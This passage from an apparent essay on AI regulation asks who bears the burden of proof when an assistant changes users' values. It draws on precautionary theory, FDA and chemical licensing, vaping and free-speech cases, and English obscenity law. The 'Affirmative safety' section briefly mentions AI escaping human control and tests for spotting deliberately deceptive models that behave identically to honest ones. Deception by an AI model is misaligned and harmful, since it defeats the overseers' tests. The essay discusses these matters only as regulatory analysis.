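The philosopher of science Daniel Steel answered with a requirement of proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In Steel's account, the principle can't be applied until someone specifies how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must then pass a test of *consistency*, which means the principle, with the same thresholds, must not also count against it. If several precautions pass, a test of *efficiency* favours the one that costs least.

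Suppose the regulator defines the harm as a lasting change in moral outlook that users never asked for, and accepts a controlled study as sufficient evidence. A study finds that the assistant causes such a change, and no study finds that going without the assistant does. The principle then counts against release but not against refusal, so it does guide the decision. Efficiency might favour a milder measure than refusal, such as banning notifications at the hour of evening prayer, if that would prevent the change.

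This answers Sunstein's objection logically. But the regulator could also define the harm as leaving people with beliefs they would give up if they were better informed. A study might then show that refusal causes the harm and release prevents it. Both versions pass Steel's consistency test but lead to opposite decisions, so the regulator must still choose between them. The priest and the sister are arguing about which one to choose.

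The moral philosopher Stephen Gardiner had earlier restricted the principle to a narrower set of cases in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for using *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, to exclude imaginary catastrophes. When these conditions hold, the ordinary side effects of caution don't cancel the case for it. Sunstein himself accepted a form of precaution against catastrophes.

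A system that might help someone build a biological weapon could meet Gardiner's conditions. A conversational assistant probably does not, because its users value what they gain from it. Anna's priest might disagree if he believes her salvation is at stake. Help with letters or homework would then matter little to him by comparison, and he would find the worst outcome as unacceptable as any could be. The restricted principle gives a clear answer when people agree on which outcomes are intolerable, but they don't agree that this one is.

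### Medicines and chemicals

In practice, licensing schemes avoid some of these difficulties by stating what the applicant must submit and what happens if it submits nothing. American drug law acquired its present default in two steps. In 1937, more than a hundred people died after taking a liquid antibacterial medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, while the drug was causing severe birth defects elsewhere.

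In 1962 Congress reversed the default. Since then a drug has stayed off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has had to show that it works as well as that it is safe. The company pays for the trials and the agency examines the results. The agency doesn't treat safety as the absence of harm, and it approves cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits outweigh them. That weighing involves value judgments, but nearly everyone agrees that a stroke is bad and that a shrinking tumour is good. (Whether the agency errs more often by approving or by refusing is a separate dispute.)

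The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, adopted in 2006, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit information about its hazards, with more required for larger quantities. This is a burden of production, since registration is not approval. For listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, the company also carries a burden of persuasion. To continue using one, it must show either that it adequately controls the risks or that the benefits to society outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other substances, the authorities must themselves show an unacceptable risk.

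The United States took nearly the opposite approach in its Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of a new chemical, but it could start production after 90 days unless the agency intervened. To order tests, the agency usually had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without the tests. About 60,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without review. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate.

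Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical before a company may sell it, and it can order tests without first showing a risk. It may not consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. For chemicals already on sale, the agency must still evaluate the risk and establish it itself. Regulators who license AI would face a similar choice about assistants that millions of people already use. Exempting them would be easiest, but it would protect the products with the most influence.

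### Two proposals for AI

Malgieri and Pasquale want to make high-risk AI unlawful by default. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they propose that the developer assess its own system's risks and certify the result. If the assessment shows high risk, the developer would have to ask a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, for approval before launch. Under their 2023 paper, the developer would submit a *justification statement* showing that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. It would also have to prove that the system is not manipulative or unfair and that its purposes are legitimate.

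Under this scheme, a company might explain a credit-scoring system by describing how it turns income and repayment history into a score, but to justify the system, the company must identify a norm and prove that the system complies with it. Malgieri and Pasquale take most of their norms from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which already obliges companies to demonstrate that they handle personal data fairly, accurately and for a stated purpose. The regulator would publish the company's statement or a summary, so that users could contest decisions or sue. Audits and renewals would catch companies that abandoned their promises after getting the licence. Fees could fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees partly fund the FDA. The duties might begin with the largest firms, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, although a small firm that scores students could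 also need a licence.

The two scholars explain "appropriate" mainly through examples. Researchers found that tiny tremors in people's mouse movements could indicate a higher likelihood of Parkinson's disease. A hospital could get a licence to use this inference for early diagnosis, but a firm that meant to use it to discriminate against people could not. A government might license facial recognition for finding terrorists, but not for fining speeding drivers. In each case the regulator judges the purpose, and most readers will probably agree with the judgment.

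Anna's assistant is a harder case. Malgieri and Pasquale start their definition of high risk from the EU's draft AI Act, which placed chatbots in a lower category. They criticise that placement, citing the dangers of commercial and political manipulation and a case in which a chatbot encouraged someone who then took their own life. Suppose, then, that the assistant needs a licence. The company can show that it was accurate and did not manipulate Anna, but in Malgieri and Pasquale's account, fairness also requires respect for users' expectations and interests. Anna got the honest answers she expected, but she also expected help with a reading group and ended up losing her religion. Even if the justification statement reported all of this truthfully, the regulator would still have to decide whether the system was appropriate.

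The second proposal is meant to make the test more exact. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI should present positive evidence that they keep risks below acceptable thresholds, and that a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. The regulator chooses the categories of risk and sets a threshold for each. Nuclear regulation similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

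Wasil and colleagues offer some thresholds only as illustrations. These are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread and significant increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power without adequate precautions. They do not give a time period for these figures. A regulator would have to specify one, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is far greater than the same risk over a century.

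They also describe the evidence a regulator could demand. *Behavioural* evidence comes from testing what a model produces. For example, a non-expert might help train a model on a task, after which an expert checks whether the model learned the task or merely learned to give answers the non-expert would accept. *Cognitive* evidence comes from the model's internal workings. Developers might have to pick out an unknown number of deliberately deceptive models from a hundred that behave identically in the test. *Developmental* evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and could include mathematical guarantees. Regulators would also look at security, safety culture and plans for emergencies. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. (Developers could combine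 such evidence in a structured safety case.)

Value corruption is not among their categories, but a regulator could add it, with a probability threshold of, say, 1 in 10,000 for "widespread corruption of users' values". A developer could estimate that probability if the regulator defined corruption as a shift of a certain size from a stated baseline. If the regulator defined it as a change for the worse, the priest might put the probability near 1 and the sister near 0. The threshold would make the standard of proof precise, but people could still disagree about what counts as corruption. Some existing categories have the same weakness, because people will disagree about which precautions against a concentration of power are "adequate".

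### E-cigarettes and an open-ended test

American law already places the burden of proof on tobacco companies under a similarly vague test. Under a 2009 statute, the FDA must refuse to authorise a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette, unless the applicant shows that marketing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The lawyers Perry, Wesneski and Chapla explain in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications to Market Flavored* that the agency weighs risks and benefits to the population as a whole, considering both smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start.

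Suppose a mango-flavoured product would lead 3,000 adults to give up cigarettes and 1,000 teenagers to take up nicotine. The statute does not specify how to weigh the benefit to the adults against the harm to the teenagers. The applicant must persuade the FDA that the benefit outweighs the harm, and the FDA decides how much weight to give each.

Two small companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied to sell e-cigarette liquids with names such as "Rainbow Road" and "Jimmy the Juice Peachy Strawberry". The FDA refused in 2021, reasoning that flavours attract young people and that it had no evidence of an offsetting benefit to adult smokers. According to Constitutional Law Reporter (2025), the kinds of evidence the agency found missing included a randomised trial and a long-term study of users. The companies replied that the FDA had never clearly told them it would expect such studies. The Fifth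 Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and accused the agency of a "regulatory switcheroo".

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* reports that Justice Samuel Alito conceded that the FDA's guidance showed an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". But the Court found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance on the evidence required and on the need to compare flavoured products with tobacco-flavoured ones. It sent one point back to the lower court, which was the FDA's failure to consider these companies' plans for keeping their products from young people after it had called such plans critical. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the agency had merely allowed applicants some flexibility, and that the need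 for rigorous evidence "should have come as no surprise" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*).

The agency later relaxed its approach. In May 2026 it authorised four Glas e-cigarettes, including the first fruit flavours (FDA, 2026). *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes the memo the agency released afterwards. Many smokers who tried Glas products switched completely during a three-month study, but the mango and blueberry versions did not do significantly better than a tobacco-flavoured one. Earlier menthol products had met that standard. The FDA explained that Glas did not have to meet it because users must unlock each device, which made young people unlikely to use it. That explanation may be sound, but the agency still changed what an applicant had to show without any change to the statute's wording.

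A law requiring AI developers to show that an assistant is "appropriate for the protection of users' values" would closely resemble this one but be harder to apply. Everyone in the e-cigarette dispute thinks it is good when a smoker quits and bad when a teenager becomes addicted. They argue about how often each happens and how much each should count. The priest and the sister, however, disagree about whether the main effect of Anna's conversations is a benefit or a harm.

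The default also depends on enforcement. In May 2026 the FDA issued guidelines that, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026), opened the way for more unauthorised products. Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports that paediatricians, parents and health groups sued, alleging that the agency was letting products skip the review the statute requires. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that subsidiaries of two large tobacco companies also allege that reviews run far past the legal deadline, delaying their products by years while illegal imports fill the shops. If the same happened with AI, developers who ignored the law would gain users while those who applied for licences waited.

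### Whether a regulator could refuse at will

The e-cigarette history supports a second objection to the precautionary position. If a company must prove that its product is "appropriate" and nobody has defined the term, a regulator can always find the proof insufficient. An official who shares the priest's outlook could refuse Anna's assistant, and a successor who shares the sister's could approve it on the same evidence. Applicants would not know which studies to run, and learning the official's views might help them more than doing research.

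Supporters of licensing can answer that regulators must give reasons and that courts can review them. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, explains it and takes account of people who relied on the old one. A court may set aside an arbitrary decision, but may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. Courts would therefore stop a regulator who refused a licence out of spite or ignored half the application, but not one who openly and consistently gave religious loyalty more weight than the applicant would like.

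A better answer is to make the regulator settle its test in public before it judges anyone. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA again on roughly this ground. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports that the court held the agency's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the decision overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million products, and that the court found the standard amounted to a "de facto ban". For AI, the thresholds in Wasil and colleagues' proposal would serve the same purpose if the regulator published them in advance. So would specific prohibitions like those Malgieri and Pasquale admire in credit law. American lenders may not use race, religion or marital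 status to score applicants, and a regulator can check for that without a theory of what makes credit fair.

Malgieri and Pasquale also reply that someone has this discretion even without licensing. The company then decides what its assistant may do to people's values, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons. They see licensing as a way for citizens to shape the technology democratically instead of resigning themselves to it. This is a good argument for taking the decision away from companies, but it doesn't show that a regulator would decide well. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that the grounds for denying a licence still need to be worked out.

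They expect free-speech objections, above all in the United States, and compare an AI licence to a parade permit. A city may regulate the route and the hour to keep the streets safe, whatever the marchers believe. The comparison works for a licence that forbids covert techniques or late-night notifications, but not for one that depends on whether honest answers about the gospels tend to make people stop praying, because the regulator would then be judging the content of the answers and their effect on belief.

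## Those who would restrict must show harm

The free-speech objection to licensing is a version of an older argument that people may do as they like until somebody shows a good reason to stop them. On this view, a regulator who wants to take an AI assistant off the market must show that the assistant does harm.

### The presumption of liberty

John Stuart Mill gave the argument its best-known form. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women*, he added that the burden of proof falls on "those who are against liberty". Mill thought that adults usually understand their own lives better than officials do, and that a majority that interferes in private conduct mostly enforces its own tastes. He blamed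 religious persecution on the idea that one man has a duty to make another religious.

Mill thought the state could punish some speech. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may arrest a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An assistant that spends six months answering Anna's questions about the gospels is much closer to the newspaper.

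Mill never defined harm precisely. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined it as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. He argued that making a person's character worse harms them only if they have an interest in having a good character. Anna's diary shows that in January she cared a great deal about keeping her faith, so the assistant arguably set back an interest of hers. But she asked the questions freely and got honest answers, so it is hard to say that anyone wronged her. The company would therefore pass Feinberg's test even if the regulator agreed with the priest about what she lost.

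### Reasons that reasonable people could accept

A second argument comes from philosophers of *public justification*, such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus, who hold that a state must justify its coercion by reasons that reasonable citizens can accept, even if those citizens disagree about religion and the good life. Gaus based this view on the presumption that coercion needs a justification, while leaving people alone does not.

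This makes public justification a rule about who bears the burden of proof, both on the facts and on what counts as harm. The precautionary arguments gave good reasons to make the company prove what its assistant does, but no reason to prefer the priest's definition of harm to the sister's. Under Gaus's argument, those who would restrict the assistant must defend their definition, and if they fail, the regulator cannot use it to justify a restriction. So if the priest and the sister are both reasonable, the regulator cannot refuse a certificate on the priest's definition, because the sister can reject it.

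In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the principle to a dispute about facts. Some people want governments to restrict AI development because they estimate a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can justify such an estimate to a sceptic, because no past event is similar enough to supply a frequency and no theory is good enough to calculate a probability, as astronomers can for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude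 that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", and that people who want to limit freedom must justify their numbers. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A reader objected in the comments that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, for which they have no better statistics. The presumption of liberty partly answers this objection, because it favors whoever wants to be left alone when the arguments are evenly balanced. But it does so only if releasing the product leaves people alone. Anna's priest could point out that nobody justified the assistant to his parish before it led a third of the congregation to stop attending. Gaus's followers would answer that the assistant coerced nobody and that Anna could have closed the app. That is true, but influence on so large a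 scale may still need some justification even when it involves no force.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer turned the presumption into a programme for regulators. He would let people try new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that a particular one will cause serious harm. Officials and courts could deal with problems as they appear, through liability suits and laws against deception. Thierer argues that nobody can foresee the best uses of an invention, so rules designed around the worst case will prevent those uses. People also adapt to new technologies. Portable cameras alarmed many Americans around 1890, and over time the public worked out when it was rude to use one.

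The argument from adaptation is weaker when people's values change. People got used to cameras while still caring about privacy. If Anna's old parish adapts to the assistant by no longer minding the empty pews, the priest will count that as part of the damage. Later remedies also work less well, because Anna doesn't want her faith back and so has no reason to sue.

### What an agency has to prove

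American law on workplace chemicals shows how demanding this burden is for a regulator. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene, an industrial chemical, to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. By 1976 OSHA's research arm considered it proven that benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came from much higher exposures. OSHA's policy in such cases was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

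Only one study suggested a danger below 10 ppm. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA expected the limit to reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers and to cost $266 million in equipment, around $200 million in running costs in the first year, and $34 million a year after that. In oil refining, the cost came to $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

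The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it tightens a limit. In a passage that only two colleagues joined, he placed the burden of proof on OSHA to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not presents a significant risk, which it had not tried to do. Stevens noted that Congress had made industry prove safety under some other statutes and could have done so in this one.

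The burden is lighter than it sounds, because the agency must show only that a significant risk more likely than not exists, and a significant risk can be small. Stevens thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. An agency that was 51 per cent sure of the second figure could therefore regulate. It could also rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA had to prove the facts about the risk, but not that leukaemia is a harm, which was not in dispute. Stevens also left OSHA to decide where between those two figures a risk becomes significant, so the agency kept some control of the criterion.

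### The stricter rule for speech

A government that wants to restrict speech has to prove more. In 1954 California began requiring veterans who claimed a property-tax exemption to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser crossed out the oath and lost the exemption. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the state could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was criminal, but held that the state had to prove the advocacy. The Court reasoned that because fact-finders make mistakes, people who must prove their speech lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the state had to prove it unlawful. It thought this especially likely where the standard is vague. A company that had to prove its assistant does not corrupt values would probably train it to avoid religion altogether, so Anna would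 have learned nothing about the gospels from it.

Maryland had a film censorship law that closely resembled licensing for value corruption. It required a board to reject films that, in the board's judgment, tended "to debase or corrupt morals", including films that presented sexual immorality as acceptable behaviour. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, tested the law by showing a French film without first submitting it to the board. Free Speech Center's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film as unobjectionable. The state admitted that the board would have approved it, but still convicted him.

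In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A state could still demand to see films in advance, but the censor had the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. The censor also had to license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and the court had to rule promptly. These conditions would remove much of what a licensing authority gains from delay. Justice William Brennan reasoned that because a censor's "business is to censor", a censor may care less than a judge about free expression. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. The Supreme Court did not decide whether "corrupt morals" was too vague to enforce.

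In 2005, California passed a law that imposed fines of up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state's lawyers cited psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link, and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to accept the legislature's prediction. The Court refused in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Under *strict scrutiny*, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content, the state must show a compelling interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it, and uncertain evidence counts against the state. The effects in the studies were small and no different from those of other media that California had not restricted, such as Saturday morning cartoons. The Court also rejected the idea that a legislature may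 remove a type of speech from protection by weighing its value against its harm to society.

That last point matters most for value corruption. Better studies might have saved California's law, but no study can show that a change in Anna's religious views is bad. *Brown* quotes an earlier ruling that moral judgments about art and literature "are for the individual to make", even if a majority disagrees.

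### A century of "deprave and corrupt"

Obscenity is the main exception in American law, and English obscenity law was for a long time the main legal attempt to protect people's values from what they read. The English test came from *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868). Henry Scott, a Protestant campaigner in Wolverhampton, had sold a pamphlet about the sexual questions that Catholic priests supposedly asked women in confession. He wanted to discredit the Church, but the judges held that his motive did not matter. They asked whether the pamphlet tended "to deprave and corrupt" people who were open to immoral influences and might get hold of it.

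Under this test, a book could be banned for everyone because it might corrupt the most impressionable reader, and a few passages were enough to condemn it. In 1928 a London magistrate ordered the destruction of *The Well of Loneliness*, a novel about love between women with almost no sex in it, and refused to hear the writers who had come to defend it. Few British judges today would call sympathy for lesbians a corruption. But if reading such books had changed the country's values, the magistrate would have said this proved that they corrupted readers.

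Parliament reformed the test in the Obscene Publications Act of 1959. Courts had to consider the work as a whole and its likely readers. Section 4 added a defence that publication was for the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art or learning, and allowed experts to testify on this. The prosecution had to prove the tendency to deprave and corrupt beyond reasonable doubt. The publisher then had to prove the public good only on the balance of probabilities. A jury could decide that a novel corrupted its readers and that the public was better off for having it, though the Act did not explain how to weigh the harm against the benefit. Penguin used the defence in 1960 for *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. It called 35 witnesses, including a bishop, and the jury acquitted.

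Appeal judges overturned several later convictions. A jury convicted the publishers of *Last Exit to Brooklyn* in 1967, and the Court of Appeal quashed the verdict the next year, partly because the trial judge had not put to the jury the argument that the novel's brutality would repel readers rather than tempt them. The editors of the magazine *Oz* won their appeal on the obscenity charge in 1971 after a judge told the jury that "obscene" could simply mean filthy or repulsive. In *DPP v. Whyte* (1972), magistrates had acquitted two booksellers because they thought the regular customers, mostly middle-aged men, were already past corrupting. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the Act protected such readers from getting worse and that an effect on the mind was enough, even if it never changed anyone's conduct.

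That is close to a legal definition of value corruption, but it was hard to prove. Courts generally barred experts from testifying about whether a publication would corrupt ordinary adults, and left jurors to judge for themselves. So although prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, they did not have to show that any reader had changed. Jurors could decide whether the burden was met according to whether they liked the book. A vague criterion can make the burden of proof meaningless whichever side carries it, so placing the burden on the state protects speakers less than Mill's followers might hope.

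In 1979 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams recommended abandoning the phrase "deprave and corrupt", the test for obscenity in Britain's Obscene Publications Act 1959. It wanted to ban only material that demonstrably harmed someone, and to leave the printed word unrestricted. Parliament did not follow the advice, and the Act is still in force. But in 2012 a London jury acquitted Michael Peacock, who had sold DVDs of extreme but lawful sex between men, and in 2019 prosecutors announced that they would generally stop bringing charges over lawful, consensual acts between adults.

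Courts can treat moral disagreement as a reason to allow restrictions on speech. In 1971 an English court convicted Richard Handyside for publishing *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave teenagers frank advice about sex and drugs. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 1976, reasoning that Europe had no uniform conception of morals, so each state should have some latitude to apply its own. Gaus would treat the same disagreement as a reason against restriction.

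### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The American cases protect an assistant only if its output counts as speech. A federal court in Florida faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025) and argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech (AEI, *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*).

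Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead on 21 May 2025. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that runs a chatbot). The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage" but let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

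Conway expected the company to show that chatbot output is speech, and it had not yet done so. She did not find that the output isn't speech. *Speiser* places the burden on the state once a case concerns speech, so if the company must first prove that its case does, it can lose before that protection applies.

Free-speech advocates think the judge got this wrong. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may tell people. The argument is stronger for the reader than for the company, because nobody at the company chose the sentences Anna read, but she had as much interest in reading them as in reading a library book. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals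 court reviewed the order.

The question has come up again in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Both Florida cases concern deaths, which everyone counts as harm, whereas a regulator who objected to honest answers about the gospels would have a much weaker case.

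A decision about human speakers may eventually matter more. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who used only talk therapy challenged the law. The state argued that it was regulating treatment, which is conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, on 31 March 2026, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument (Religion Clause, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Most Applications of Conversion Therapy Ban*, 2026). Because the law regulated the therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, warning that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable" (quoted by CAFE).

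Talk therapy is speech meant to change a person. If courts also treat an assistant's output as speech, a rule that let assistants strengthen religious faith but not weaken it would face the same test as Colorado's law. A rule against causing any large change in a person's outlook might avoid the charge of taking sides, but it would also stop the assistant from talking the young man out of violence.

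### Harms that nobody can prove in time

Critics of the presumption say that some harms are too slow and too thinly spread for anyone to prove before the damage is done. The aftermath of the Benzene case supports them. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) found more than three times the expected rate of leukaemia deaths in a group of exposed workers. In September of that year OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the limit of 1 ppm, and The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) notes that this time it held. The agency had proved its case nine years after its first attempt. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm in those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. (Some of the workers it counted were breathing more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already forbade.)

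Stevens had anticipated the problem and suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, then tighten the limit if the results were bad. OSHA later did something similar for cottonseed mills, requiring medical checks on workers without setting an exposure limit. According to a Department of Justice brief, the agency found too little evidence of significant risk from the dust, but medical experts unanimously recommended the checks, partly to gather better evidence.

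A regulator could likewise leave an assistant on sale and require the company to follow a sample of users. The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 4 per cent of churchgoers stop attending in an ordinary year, and that the assistant raises this to 4.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 25,500 churchgoers with the assistant and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If ten million churchgoers used the assistant, that increase would mean 50,000 more people a year who stop attending. A company with that many users could run the study, though it would have to withhold the assistant from half the sample.

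Monitoring works for benzene because the people who read the results still consider leukaemia a harm, but a public used to the assistant might see nothing to correct in the churchgoing figures. A follower of Mill could answer that if well-informed people don't want their old values back, the state has no right to call the change a harm. The priest would object that people who have been successfully corrupted don't want their old values back either.

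### Evidence in the company's hands

The other common complaint is that a regulator who must prove harm depends on evidence held by the company it regulates. Defenders of the presumption reply that the company can bear the burden of producing evidence while the regulator keeps the burden of persuasion. Even *Speiser* quotes an older ruling that lets a state require an accused person to produce evidence if that person has better "opportunities for knowledge" and the requirement causes no hardship or oppression. A legislature could therefore compel disclosure and still make the government prove its case in court, as a bill drafted by Anthropic would for catastrophic risks.

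This is a good reply where the records exist. But the company may never have run the relevant study. The regulator would then need the power to order one without first showing a risk, a power the EPA generally lacked for chemicals until 2016.

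## The burden shifts once some evidence is shown

A regulator that can order a study still needs a rule about when to order one. If it orders one for every product, the scheme comes close to licensing before release. If it waits until someone has proved harm, the study comes too late to help prove it. Courts have long used a rule in between, under which the person who complains must present a modest amount of evidence and the other side must then answer it. This rule prevents a complainant with only a suspicion from putting a company to much expense, while also preventing the company from winning simply by withholding its records.

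Some of these rules shift only the burden of production, so the company has to respond with evidence. Others shift the burden of persuasion, so the company loses if the court remains in doubt.

### Discrimination at work

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He protested that the company's employment practices were racist, and joined a "stall-in" in which drivers blocked the roads to its St. Louis plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, it rejected Green's application because of the protest.

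Employers rarely write down that they rejected someone for being Black, so the U.S. Supreme Court set out a way to prove discrimination without such a record in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant must first show that they belong to a racial minority, that they applied and were qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected them, and that it kept looking for people with the same qualifications. This rules out the most common innocent explanations. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the applicant may try to show that the reason is a pretext, for instance because the company kept white workers who had done something similar. McDonnell Douglas said it rejected Green because he had taken part in a "stall-in", a protest that blocked roads to its plant. Green could not show that this reason was a pretext, and he lost when the case went back to the trial court.

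*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) concerned Joyce Burdine, whose employer had passed her over for promotion and then dismissed her in a reorganisation. An appeals court wanted the employer to prove its reasons, and to prove that the people it preferred were better qualified. The Supreme Court held that the employer needed only to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, clear enough for Burdine to contest. The employer didn't have to persuade the court that this was its real reason, because the burden of persuasion stayed with Burdine throughout.

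So an employer that gives no reason for its decision will lose, but one that gives a poor reason may still win. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved both reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, but wasn't convinced that the real reason was race. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge could find for the employer.

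The European Court of Justice went further in the Danfoss case of 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their pay but not how the company had calculated it. Their union compared 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85 per cent more than the women on average. The Court held that if a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Danfoss would therefore have to reveal how it awarded the supplements and justify some of the criteria, for example by showing that the training it rewarded mattered for the work.

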